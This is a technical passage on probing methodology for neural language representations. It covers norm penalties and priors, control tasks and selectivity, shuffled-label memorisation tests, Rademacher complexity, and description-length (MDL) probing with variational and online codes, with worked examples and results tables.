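Researchers can directly compare the norms of probes trained on the same representation for the same task. The weights all multiply the same inputs, so a larger norm means heavier weighting. When the probes are trained on different representations, such as two layers or two models, the activations may differ in scale for reasons unrelated to the property under study. If they do, the norms are not comparable until the inputs have been rescaled to a common scale.

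There are several ways to normalize the representations, and they remove different things. Dividing all the representations by their typical length removes overall scale. Giving each entry a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 also removes differences in scale between entries, but the result depends on the choice of axes. *Whitening* removes the most, because it transforms the vectors so that every entry has variance 1 and no two entries are correlated. If two representations differ by an invertible linear map, their whitened versions differ only by a rotation, so a probe needs the same nuclear norm for both.

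Whitening has two drawbacks, though. It makes all directions vary equally, but one reason to use a norm is that it favors representations in which the relevant directions vary a lot. Whitening also magnifies directions that may contain little but noise. Whether to whiten depends on which differences between the representations the researcher considers arbitrary.

Neither Hewitt and Manning nor Hewitt and Liang mention standardising their inputs, but this hardly matters for their rank experiments. It matters more for Pimentel and colleagues, who used the nuclear norm to compare BERT with other representations. They don't mention standardisation in either the original or the revised version of their paper, though their code may have included it. The developers of probe_ably, a software package for probing, adapted its linear probe from the *Pareto Probing* code, and their version divides each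 vector by its length before passing it to the probe. This is weak evidence about the original experiments, because the developers may have added that step themselves.

Dividing each vector by its length would cancel a tenfold rescaling, but not a stretch along one direction. It also wouldn't centre the vectors. That matters in probe_ably, which penalises the probe's constants as well as its weights, because shifting all the representations changes the constants the probe needs.

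A second problem concerns the one-hot encodings, which did well in these comparisons. Pimentel and colleagues gave each word a random vector and trained those vectors together with the probe, but kept all other representations frozen. The nuclear norm covers only the probe's matrix. Without rescaling, training could lengthen the word vectors and shrink the matrix, which would reduce the penalty without changing any predictions. Even if every vector has length 1, training can still move the vectors of words with the same tag closer together, which makes the tags easier to predict without increasing the penalty.

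Rank does not have this loophole. If $E$ is the matrix of word vectors, the whole system computes $WE$, whose rank is never higher than that of $W$. Training the vectors therefore cannot raise the rank of the one-hot probe above the stated rank. Pimentel and colleagues report a similar trend for rank and nuclear norm, so the loophole probably doesn't fully explain why one-hot encodings do well. But the exact norms for one-hot encodings can't be compared fairly with BERT's.

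### Norm penalties as priors

In Bayesian statistics, a *prior* $p(W)$ is a probability distribution over a probe's weights $W$ before training on any labels. The most probable weights after training maximise the likelihood times the prior. Taking negative logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the same weights minimise the usual loss plus the penalty $-\log p(W)$. Any penalty of this form therefore corresponds to a prior over the weights.

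The best-known case is weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. This sum is the square of the matrix's *Frobenius norm*, $\lVert W \rVert_F$. If each weight independently has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance $s^2$, then

$$-\log p(W) = \frac{\lVert W \rVert_F^2}{2s^2} + \text{constant}.$$

The textbook chapter *Dropout*, from Dive into Deep Learning, also justifies the penalty as a prior on the weights. A narrower prior corresponds to a stronger penalty. If the representation is multiplied by 10, the prior has to be ten times narrower to express the same belief about the scores.

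Pimentel and colleagues try to justify the nuclear norm in a similar way. They define a prior proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W \rVert_*^2)$ and state that it is equivalent to a *matrix normal*, a Gaussian distribution for matrices. With the settings they choose, the matrix normal is the independent Gaussian prior above, so their claim holds only if $\lVert W \rVert_*^2 = \lVert W \rVert_F^2$.

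The squared Frobenius norm of a matrix generally differs from its squared nuclear norm. The first is the sum of the squared singular values, and the second is the square of the sum of the singular values. For singular values of 3 and 4, the first is $9 + 16 = 25$ and the second is $7^2 = 49$. The two are equal only for matrices of rank 0 or 1, which have at most one nonzero singular value. If all 45 singular values of a tagging probe were equal and nonzero, the squared nuclear norm would be 45 times the squared Frobenius norm.

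The main reason to use the nuclear norm is that it favors low-rank probes, which a Gaussian prior does not. For example, a matrix with singular values 3 and 4 and a rank-1 matrix whose only nonzero singular value is 5 both have a squared Frobenius norm of 25, so the Gaussian prior gives them equal density. With $\lambda = 1$, the squared nuclear norm prior gives the rank-1 matrix $e^{12}$ (about 163,000) times the density of the other matrix.

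The error is still in the revised version, but it does not affect the experiments. Pimentel and colleagues used the nuclear norm itself as the penalty in the training objective, and the accuracies and norms they plotted do not depend on interpreting it as a prior. The prior uses the square of the norm, but this difference matters little because the two penalties lead to the same best probes at different values of $\lambda$, except for the probe with all weights at zero. Pimentel and colleagues' more general warning that the choice of prior can favour almost any probe also stands.

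The conversion from the nuclear norm to description length fails. Converting a norm into bits requires the full prior, including the constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1, and the Gaussian constant is the wrong one for the nuclear norm.

There is a correct link between the nuclear norm and Gaussian priors, which goes through the factorisation. If $W = LR$ and the inner dimension is large enough, then

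$$\lVert W \rVert_* = \min_{LR = W} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert L \rVert_F^2 + \lVert R \rVert_F^2\big).$$

For a single weight of 4, the factors 2 and 2 give $\tfrac12(4 + 4) = 4$, while the factors 4 and 1 give $\tfrac12(16 + 1) = 8.5$. Independent Gaussian priors on the two factors, with the same variance, therefore lead to the same best probe as a nuclear norm penalty on their product. Probes like Hewitt and Liang's train $L$ and $R$ separately, so ordinary weight decay on the two factors favours a low-rank product, whereas the same weight decay on a single matrix $A$ would not.

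## How much random labelling a probe can memorise

The rank and the nuclear norm describe a weight matrix, so they are of little use for probes with hidden layers. We can measure the complexity of any probe by how well it learns random labels. The probe can only get these labels right by storing them, so its accuracy shows how much it can memorise.

Researchers can randomise labels in two ways, which need different scoring. They can give each distinct word the same random label at every occurrence. A memorised label is then still correct in a new sentence, so accuracy on held-out text measures memorisation. Alternatively, they can give every occurrence its own random label. No probe can then predict the labels of new text, so only accuracy on the training text measures memorisation.

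### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang give an example of the first kind. They assigned a random tag to each distinct word, so "plant" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence and "tree" as a comma. They drew the tags in proportion to their frequency in real text, so common tags stayed common. They call this kind of task a *control task*.

To label "plant" correctly, the probe has to identify the word from its vector and have memorised its tag. The tag of "tree" doesn't help, because tags are assigned at random. The probe can only guess the tags of words that never occurred in training, which limits the accuracy of even a perfect memoriser.

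*Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. It is $97.2 - 71.2 = 26.0$ points for the linear probe and $97.3 - 92.8 = 4.5$ points for the MLP with 1,000 hidden units. Only the control accuracy measures complexity. Selectivity combines it with accuracy on the real task, and can be high even for an inaccurate probe. A probe with 80% accuracy on the real task and 40% on the control task would have a selectivity of 40 points but be a poor tagger. Hewitt and Liang therefore look for probes with both high selectivity and high accuracy.

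Selectivities from different tasks are not comparable either. Hewitt and Liang also tested probes that find the word each word depends on. In the control task, each distinct word is randomly assigned one of three rules, which link it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. An MLP with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task, a selectivity of −0.7, so memorising one of three rules per word was easier for it than finding the real links.

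### Which restrictions reduce memorisation

Hewitt and Liang then tried five ways of restricting their probes, all on the first layer of ELMo. By default, the probes had a rank or width of 1,000 and trained on all 39,832 sentences for up to 100,000 steps, without weight decay or dropout. Dropout sets a random share of a probe's inputs or hidden units to zero at each training step.

| Restriction | Settings tried for tagging | Effect on tagging probes |
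|---|---|---|
| Rank or width | 2, 4, 10, 45 | Higher selectivity at little cost in accuracy |
| Training sentences | 4,000 or 400 | Higher selectivity at little cost in accuracy |
| Weight decay | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 | Worked, but only at some settings |
| Dropout | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | No consistent gain for MLPs |
| Early stopping | 1,500 to 50,000 steps | Little effect |

The most surprising result was that dropout failed, because it was the most popular way to restrict probes at the time. With 40% dropout, the linear probe's control accuracy fell from 71.2% to 67.3%, but the one-hidden-layer MLP's rose from 92.8% to 93.4%. A likely reason is that dropout mainly discourages a network from fitting individual training examples. The control task gives a word the same label every time it occurs, so a method that helps a probe generalise to new sentences can also help it on the control task.

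The results were different for dependency links. Early stopping made the MLPs more selective, and dropout raised the selectivity of the simplest probe from 6.6 to 16.7. Cutting the training data, which had worked well for tagging, substantially reduced accuracy on the real task. The restrictions that worked did so only within a narrow range of settings, so a researcher can't adopt one and assume the probe is selective.

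For tagging, Hewitt and Liang settled on a rank or width of 10:

| Probe | Weights | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, full rank | 46,080 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 10,690 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 10,690 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 1,069,000 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

(One sentence in their paper gives the width of the smaller MLP as 45, but the results table and the rest of the text say 10.)

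The two probes in the middle of the table differ only in the ReLU, yet the MLP got about 6,700 more of the 40,117 random tags right. On the real task, the difference was about 80 words. A linear probe has to give each tag a single convex region of the space, but words that share a random tag are scattered across it. The ReLU lets the MLP give one tag several separate regions. Parameter counts therefore can't replace a memorisation test when the probes have different architectures.

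### Shuffling the labels word by word

Pimentel and colleagues instead shuffled the labels across every word occurrence in the training set, so "plant" might be labelled a verb in one sentence and a comma in the next. They trained the probe on these labels and measured its complexity by its accuracy on the same training set. They call this measure *label-shuffled*. The idea comes from Zhang and colleagues, who in 2017 trained image classifiers on shuffled labels to show how much the classifiers could memorise.

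A stricter version, *fully shuffled* complexity, also randomises the order of the words in the text. Neural networks can use regularities in their inputs to memorise labels, even random ones, and shuffling the words removes the regularities of normal sentences. The difference between the two scores shows how much the probe relies on those regularities to memorise labels. The stricter version makes sense only for representations that depend on context. fastText, for example, gives each word one fixed vector, so shuffling the words doesn't change their vectors.

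Both measures can compare probes of different architectures without requiring a penalty or any change to the training procedure. For every combination of language, representation and task, Pimentel and colleagues drew 50 random architectures with up to five hidden layers, 32 to 1,024 hidden units and up to 50% dropout. They trained each one on the real labels and again on the shuffled ones. An architecture with no hidden layers is a linear probe, so linear probes and MLPs shared one scale.

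A probe's score on shuffled labels also depends on the size of the training set. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) reports 2,997 training words for a Marathi dataset and 203,762 for an English one. A linear probe on BERT's 768-dimensional representations has nearly four weights for every Marathi training word, but only one for every 17 English words. It will memorise a much larger share of the shuffled Marathi labels, although it is hardly more complex than the English probe. Label-shuffled scores are therefore comparable only between probes trained on the same data.

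A probe can get some shuffled labels right without memorising anything about individual words. If 30% of the labels are "noun", a probe that always answers "noun" gets 30% of them right.

### The link to Rademacher complexity

In learning theory, the standard measure of how well a family of classifiers can fit random labels is its *Rademacher complexity*. For two classes, *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024) gives it as

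$$R(F) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_{f \in F} \frac{y_1 f(h_1) + \dots + y_n f(h_n)}{n}\Big].$$

Here $F$ is the probe family, $h_1, \dots, h_n$ are the representations, and each label $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The probe's prediction $f(h_i)$ is also $+1$ or $-1$, so each product $y_i f(h_i)$ is $+1$ for a correct answer and $-1$ for a wrong one. The average of these products is twice the accuracy minus 1. The maximum is the average for the best probe in the family on a given set of random labels, and the expectation is the mean of that maximum over all such sets.

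Suppose there are two representations and the family contains only two probes, one that always outputs $+1$ and one that always outputs $-1$. When both labels are the same, one of the probes labels both correctly, for a score of 1. When the labels differ, either probe gets one right and one wrong, for a score of 0. The complexity is the average score over the four equally likely labellings, which is 0.5. A family that could fit all four labellings would have a complexity of 1, and a family with only one probe would have a complexity of 0.

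Label-shuffled accuracy is a practical measure related to this quantity, but it differs in three ways. First, training may not find the best probe in the family, so the result can understate what the family could memorise. Second, one shuffle gives only one sample of the average. The usual remedy is to refit the classifier on many sets of random labels, which *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes takes a lot of computation. Third, the simple formula for converting accuracy into this quantity works only for two classes. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that it does not extend naturally to more, and tagging tasks have a dozen or more.

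Rademacher complexity depends on the actual representations, which are the $h_i$ in the formula. The VC dimension, an older measure of capacity, instead considers the inputs for which the probe family can produce the most varied labellings. So even in theory, the ability to fit random labels depends on both the probe family and the set of representations.

### The representation also affects the score

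Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, used this dependence as an objection to control tasks. They trained ordinary probes on the representations of GPT-2, an early transformer language model. They also trained a prefix, a list of vectors placed before the input, that makes GPT-2 itself output the tag. They repeated the experiment on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

| Method | Real tags, GPT-2 | Random tags, GPT-2 | Selectivity, GPT-2 | Random tags, random weights |
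|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 7.7% |
| MLP probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 35.8% |

Accuracy on the control task fell sharply for all three methods when GPT-2's weights were random, so it depends on the representation as well as the probe. Li and colleagues conclude that a representation can contain the answer even when the labels are random. They are right, because the word determines the label, and GPT-2 learned vectors that make the word easy to identify, although it never learned the random labels themselves.

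Hewitt and Liang knew about this dependence and used it to compare ELMo's layers. In one experiment, they replaced ELMo's trained LSTM layers with an untrained one but kept its trained word vectors. The linear probe's control accuracy was higher on the untrained layer (75.7%) than on the trained first layer (71.2%), the opposite of the GPT-2 result. The two results are compatible because an untrained layer on top of good word vectors leaves the words easy to identify, while randomising all of GPT-2's weights makes them harder to identify.

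This dependence is not a problem when comparing probes on the same representation. The prompting result is more of a problem, because prompting was the least selective method on the trained model but learned almost nothing from the random one. A prefix changes the activations inside GPT-2, so prompting is not a probe on frozen representations, and some of the memorising may happen in the network itself. The two ordinary probes also had different inputs, since the linear probe read only the last layer and the MLP read a weighted mix of all layers. The experiment is a good reason not to use selectivity to compare methods that read a network in different ways, but it does not undermine comparisons such as the one between the 10-unit MLP and the rank-10 linear probe.

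Label-shuffled complexity also depends on the representation being probed. In a one-hot encoding or in fastText, every occurrence of a word has the same vector, so no probe can give two occurrences different labels. If "the" occurs 10,000 times with shuffled labels, even the largest MLP can correctly label only the occurrences that have the word's most common label. BERT gives a word different vectors in different sentences, which removes this limit. The same architecture can therefore score as more complex on BERT than on fastText just because BERT's vectors are easier to tell apart.

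### Whether memorisation counts against a probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues agree that probes need baselines but object to control tasks, mainly because the best solution to a control task is trivial. A lookup table that returns each word's training label, and the most common label for unknown words, is optimal and has no learned parameters. The real task is different because words such as "love" can be nouns or verbs. They also ask why researchers should penalise memorisation, when people learn much of their language, including the meanings of words, by memorising it.

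The first complaint describes the task accurately but is not an objection to it, because the task is meant to be one that a probe can solve only by memorising. The lookup table is also given the word itself, whereas a probe has to recover it from a vector. As for the second complaint, people do memorise words, but the tags a probe memorises come from its own training labels, so they are not evidence of what the network learned.

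The two sides also disagree about a specific error. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", MLP probes often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. Linear probes made this mistake less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" in a way that ELMo does not. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues reply that the MLP is more accurate overall, so choosing the more selective probe would lead to more misreadings. Neither argument is strong, because the first is a guess based on inspecting errors and the second relies on an accuracy difference of only 0.1 points.

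Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend control tasks by arguing that the critics' alternative, the *control function*, is nearly equivalent. A control function keeps the real labels and removes information from the representation, for example by replacing each vector with one that depends only on the word. Zhu and Rudzicz find that the two criteria have errors of almost the same form when measured by the probes' loss instead of their accuracy.

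Their proof that the errors are equal, apart from irrelevant terms, assumes that the random labels are independent of the representation. This is true when labels are shuffled occurrence by occurrence, but not in control tasks, where the word determines the label and can be identified from the representation.

The experiments do not show close agreement between the two criteria either. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, their rank correlation was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion correlated about as weakly, at 0.06 to 0.18. That comparison more naturally suggests that how probes rank by selectivity depends heavily on whether one measures accuracy or loss.

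### Random labels in current research

Researchers now use random labels for many properties other than those of words, but they first have to decide what a probe might memorise. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) includes probes that predict how common two- and three-word sequences are. The control tasks for these probes assign one random value to each distinct sequence instead of to each word.

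In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) recorded a language model's activations at every point of its step-by-step reasoning. They then inserted each activation vector into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the vector by whether the answer was correct. A linear probe learned to predict this label. Vectors from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe might score well just by detecting how far along the reasoning was, and they had to control for position.

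They therefore trained two kinds of control probe. In the *origin control*, all vectors from the same position (for example, the 20th word-piece of the reasoning) get the same random label, whatever the question. This is Hewitt and Liang's control task with positions in place of words. The *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but a vector's label no longer depends on its question.

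The table gives averages over 25 reasoning tasks. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the probe ranks a random successful vector above a random unsuccessful one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The probes can detect position to some extent, but position explains only a small part of their success. The one exception was a causal judgement task with Qwen, where the real probe scored 0.524, slightly below its origin control.

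Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues used shuffled labels to check a probe on a robot-control model in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026). The probe predicts what fraction of a task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. They varied the probe's hidden layer from 0 to 1,024 units and trained each version on the true labels and on labels shuffled across all recorded moments. Even the widest probes did much better on the true labels, and the researchers conclude that progress is a meaningful property of the probed layer.

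Their procedure records both training and validation error, but only the training error can show how much a wider probe memorises. On new robot runs, no probe of any width can do better on shuffled labels than always answering 0.5, which gives an average error of about 0.25. A gap in validation error between real and shuffled labels would therefore show that progress is predictable, but it would not measure the probe's capacity.

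The same problem affects *Cosine Misleads* (2026), which probes vision-language models for the answers to multiple-choice questions. Its control gives each question a random answer from A to D, and it attributes any above-chance accuracy on this control to the probe's capacity. But if the test questions are not in the training set, even a probe with unlimited memory will average 25% on the control, so the reported selectivity is just the probe's accuracy on the real answers minus chance.

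*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, leaves out control tasks because its training and test sets share no words, so memorising words can't help the probe. This is a sensible way to rule out memorisation, but a powerful probe might still learn to count letters itself from information about spelling.

When memorised labels carry over to the test, the control can prevent false conclusions. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained MLPs with 1,024 hidden units to read tasks from *function vectors*, which make a language model perform a task when added to its activations. On a task about the colours of objects, the correct colour was among the probe's ten best guesses at least 82% of the time in all six models. But the probes did as well or better on random labels. There were only about eight colours, so a probe that had learned the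 list could include nearly all of them in its ten guesses.

A probe can reach high selectivity through a shortcut, so Barez and colleagues go too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the property. For example, English words ending in "-ly" are often adverbs, and a probe could learn this rule from a representation that contains only spelling. Random tags are unrelated to spelling, so the probe would do much better on the real task. *Excess Separability* (2026), which probes models for signs that they saw benchmark questions during training, therefore supplements random labels with a second control, the strongest classifier that can separate its two sets of questions using only surface differences.

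## Description length: counting the bits

A memorisation test measures a probe's complexity separately from its accuracy on the real task. Description length combines the two into one number, the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. A probe that predicts the labels well shortens the message, but the receiver needs the probe too, and a complicated probe makes the message longer.

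### The sender and the receiver

Voita and Titov describe the setting with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the representations $h_1, \dots, h_n$ of $n$ words. Only Alice has the labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, each one of $K$ tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. The researcher calculates how long the message would be without sending it.

Suppose that both already have the same probe $p$, which gives every possible tag a probability. Information theory shows that Alice can then send a tag at a cost of $-\log_2 p(y \mid h)$ bits. A tag with probability 0.5 costs 1 bit, one with probability 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, and one with probability 0.01 costs 6.6 bits. These ideal lengths need not be whole numbers, because, as *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) notes, arithmetic coding can encode a whole sequence with little overhead. The total for all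 the labels is

$$L_p = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i),$$

which is the usual training loss of a probe, expressed in bits.

The *uniform code* needs no probe. It gives each of the $K$ tags the same probability, so each label takes $\log_2 K$ bits and a message of $n$ labels takes $n \log_2 K$ bits. For the tagging data this is $950{,}028 \times \log_2 45$, or about 5,217,000 bits.

Voita and Titov divide this number by a probe's codelength and call the result *compression*. For one online codelength of 96 kbits, they report a compression of 53. These figures agree if a kbit is 1,024 bits, which makes the uniform code 5,095 kbits long and gives $5{,}095 / 96 \approx 53$. With kbits of 1,000 bits, the compression would be 54. Not all papers define compression this way. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) also divides the uniform codelength by the probe's, but *Gender Encoding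 Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) divides the probe's by the uniform one, which would turn 53 into 0.019.

If Alice and Bob also know how common each tag is, they can use fewer bits than the uniform code without looking at the representations. Voita and Titov point out that the average saving beyond this second baseline can't exceed the mutual information between representations and labels. Two representations with the same mutual information can have very different codelengths, because one may need a much more complicated probe.

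### Sending the probe: the two-part and variational codes

In practice Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe. With a *two-part code*, Alice first sends the probe's weights $\theta$ and then uses the probe to send the labels:

$$L_{\text{two-part}} = L(\theta) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i).$$

To count the bits needed to encode the weights, Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a prior $\alpha(\theta)$ and a precision $\epsilon$. They need the precision because code lengths are calculated from probabilities, and a prior over continuous weights gives only a density at each value. If Alice rounds a weight to the nearest multiple of $\epsilon$, the rounded value has a probability of about $\alpha(\theta)\,\epsilon$, so encoding it takes about $-\log_2(\alpha(\theta)\,\epsilon)$ bits. With a standard normal prior and a precision of 0.01, a weight near zero takes about 8 bits.

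Sending a large probe's weights this way takes far too many bits. Voita and Titov's default probe is an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units and 2,069,000 weights. Even if all the weights were near zero, sending them would take 16.5 million bits, more than three times as many as sending the labels without a probe.

The *variational code* saves bits on weights whose exact values hardly matter. Training produces a distribution $\beta$ over the weights instead of a single setting. The distribution is narrow for weights that need precise values and wide for the rest. Alice draws the weights $\theta$ from $\beta$ and sends them at precision $\epsilon$, which takes $-\log_2(\alpha(\theta)\,\epsilon^m)$ bits, where $m$ is the number of weights.

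Alice then gets some of these bits back. Drawing $\theta$ from $\beta$ takes $-\log_2(\beta(\theta)\,\epsilon^m)$ random bits, and she can use bits from some other message in their place. Once Bob has decoded the labels, he can repeat her training, work out $\beta$, and recover those bits from the weights she chose. When Alice subtracts them from her costs, the precision cancels and $\log_2 \beta(\theta) - \log_2 \alpha(\theta)$ remains. Its average over $\beta$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $\beta$ from the prior, so the expected codelength is

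$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\big[L_{p_\theta}\big],$$

where $L_{p_\theta}$ is the cost of sending the labels with the probe whose weights are $\theta$.

Suppose a weight has a standard normal prior, and training gives it a normal distribution with mean 1. The weight adds 3.3 bits to the probe's description length if the trained distribution has a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 1.2 bits if it is 0.5. A weight whose distribution stays equal to the prior adds nothing, so a probe can have a million unused weights and still have a short description.

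Training minimises the whole expression, so it balances the bits needed to describe the probe against the bits needed to correct its errors. Voita and Titov chose a prior that pushes many weights to zero and removes entire hidden units. The size of the remaining network gives them a second measure of complexity.

### The online code

With the *online code*, Alice never sends any weights. She and Bob train the same probe in parallel as the labels arrive:

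1. They agree on the probe's architecture, its random seeds, the training procedure, the order of the examples, and the points $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$ at which each block of labels ends.
2. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels with the uniform code, which costs $t_1 \log_2 K$ bits.
3. Both train a probe on all the labels sent so far. They follow the same procedure on the same data, so they end up with identical probes.
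4. Alice encodes the next block with this probe. The cost is the probe's total loss on that block, in bits.
5. Bob decodes the block, and they repeat steps 3 and 4 until he has all the labels.
6. The codelength is the sum of the costs of all blocks.

If $\theta_j$ stands for the weights after training on the first $t_j$ labels, the total is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{j=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{i=t_j+1}^{t_{j+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_j}(y_i \mid h_i).$$

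For example, four labels from two classes can be sent in two blocks of two. The first block takes 2 bits. If a probe trained on it gives the next two correct labels probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, they take 0.32 and 0.15 bits. The total is 2.47 bits, compared with 4 for the uniform code. A representation that lets a probe learn from few examples therefore gets a short code, which is why codelength is closely related to the area under a learning curve.

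The exact version of this code would require a new probe after every label, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) notes, so researchers encode the labels in blocks. Voita and Titov end the first block at 0.1% of the data and roughly double the total with each new block, so the last probe trains on half of the data and encodes the other half. The first block contains about 950 tags and takes 5.1 kbits to encode. Encoding the remaining blocks takes ten probes, whose training sets together contain about as many words as the full dataset. The online code is easier to implement than the variational one because it uses an ordinary probe and loss.

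### Real tags against random tags

Voita and Titov tested both codes using Hewitt and Liang's real and random tags and their large default MLP, which was known to have low selectivity. They probed ELMo's two LSTM layers and layer 0, the word vectors that the LSTMs receive as input. These vectors don't depend on the surrounding sentence. Each cell gives the result for the real tags, then for the random tags.

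| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kbits) | Online code (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, because the random tag depends only on the word, while a word such as "plant" can have different real tags in different sentences. But the online code needs 302 kbits for the random tags and only 173 kbits for the real ones, because the probe has to learn each word's random tag separately. Codelength therefore suggests that layer 0 encodes parts of speech better than an arbitrary list of tags, the opposite of what accuracy suggests.

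Part of this difference would appear with any representation. Suppose a text has 40,000 distinct words and their random tags carry 4 bits of information each. Even a perfect code would need 160,000 bits on average, because one word's tag doesn't help predict another's. Real tags follow shared patterns, so they are easier to compress. But the representation also matters, since the random tags take more than twice as many bits to encode at layer 2 as at layer 0.

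The variational code shows how much of the network each task needs. The probes started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives how many inputs and hidden units remained after training, and how many weights connected them to one another and to the 45 tags.

| Layer | Units left, real tags | Weights | Units left, random tags | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406–33–49 | 17,220 | 427–214–137 | 126,861 |
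| 1 | 664–55–35 | 40,020 | 824–272–260 | 306,548 |
| 2 | 750–75–41 | 61,170 | 815–308–481 | 420,813 |

At every layer, the probe needed around seven times as many weights for the random tags as for the real ones. Here, training produced a small probe for the real tags automatically, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to try several widths by hand to find out that a small one was enough.

Voita and Titov then repeated the experiment in ten settings, using one or two hidden layers of 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight settings. It was higher on the real tags only for the two probes with 50 units per layer, by 0.6 and 1.0 points. The codelengths were much shorter for the real tags in all ten settings. The online code took 163 to 173 kbits for the real tags and 275 to 438 kbits for the random ones.

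The codelength for the real tags therefore hardly depends on the probe's size, but it does for the random tags. With one hidden layer, the codelength for the random tags rose from 275 kbits at 1,000 units to 438 kbits at 50, because a narrow probe can't store all the tags and Alice needs more bits to send the ones it gets wrong. A longer code can mean that a probe is too weak for the task. The ten settings differed only in depth and width, so they don't show how stable the codelengths are under other training procedures or on other data.

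### Reading the probe's cost from the online code

The variational code has a separate term for the cost of the probe. In the online code every bit goes towards sending a label, so Voita and Titov estimate the probe's cost by subtraction. After the last block, Bob can train on all the labels and obtain the final probe, $\theta^*$, without receiving anything more. If he had had this probe from the start, the labels would have cost only

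$$\hat L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_{\theta^*}(y_i \mid h_i).$$

The difference, $R = L_{\text{online}} - \hat L$, is the number of extra bits needed because the probe is not known in advance. In the example with four labels, suppose the final probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.95. Then $\hat L$ is 0.30 bits and $R$ is about 2.2 bits. On the tagging data, this estimate shows the same trends as the variational code, with far fewer bits for the real tags' probe than for the random tags' probe.

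This subtraction is intuitive, but it leaves open what kind of description of the probe $R$ measures. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call $R$ the *prequential regret* and prove a theorem about it. They consider all the labels that could have occurred with the given representations $X$, and the weights that training would produce from each set of labels. This gives a probability distribution $T(\theta \mid X)$ over trained weights. If training is deterministic, the theorem states that, under a condition discussed below,

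$$\mathbb{E}[R] \;\ge\; H_T(\theta \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q_{\text{online}})\big].$$

The term $H_T(\theta \mid X)$ is the entropy of that distribution, which is the average number of bits needed to specify the trained weights to someone who knows the representations and the training procedure but not the labels. The KL term measures how far the online predictions $Q_{\text{online}}$ are from the true label probabilities $P$. It is never negative, so the average regret is at least as large as the average description length of the trained probe. Bits that come from randomness in training don't count, for the same reason that Alice gets bits back in the variational code.

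The proof is short. By definition, $R$ is the logarithm of the probability that the final probe gives the training labels, divided by the probability $Q_{\text{online}}$ gives them. The theorem assumes that

$$p_{\theta^*}(y \mid X) \ge T(y \mid X, \theta^*),$$

where the right-hand side is the probability that these were the training labels, given the weights that training produced. Replacing the final probe's probability with this smaller one can only lower $R$. Bayes' rule then gives

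$$\frac{T(y \mid X, \theta^*)}{P(y \mid X)} = \frac{T(\theta^* \mid X, y)}{T(\theta^* \mid X)},$$

which turns a statement about labels into one about weights. Taking logarithms and averaging produces the bound.

The theorem supports part of Voita and Titov's reading. When the assumption holds, a low average regret means the probe has a short description relative to its training procedure. A high regret doesn't show that the description is long, because $R$ is only an upper bound.

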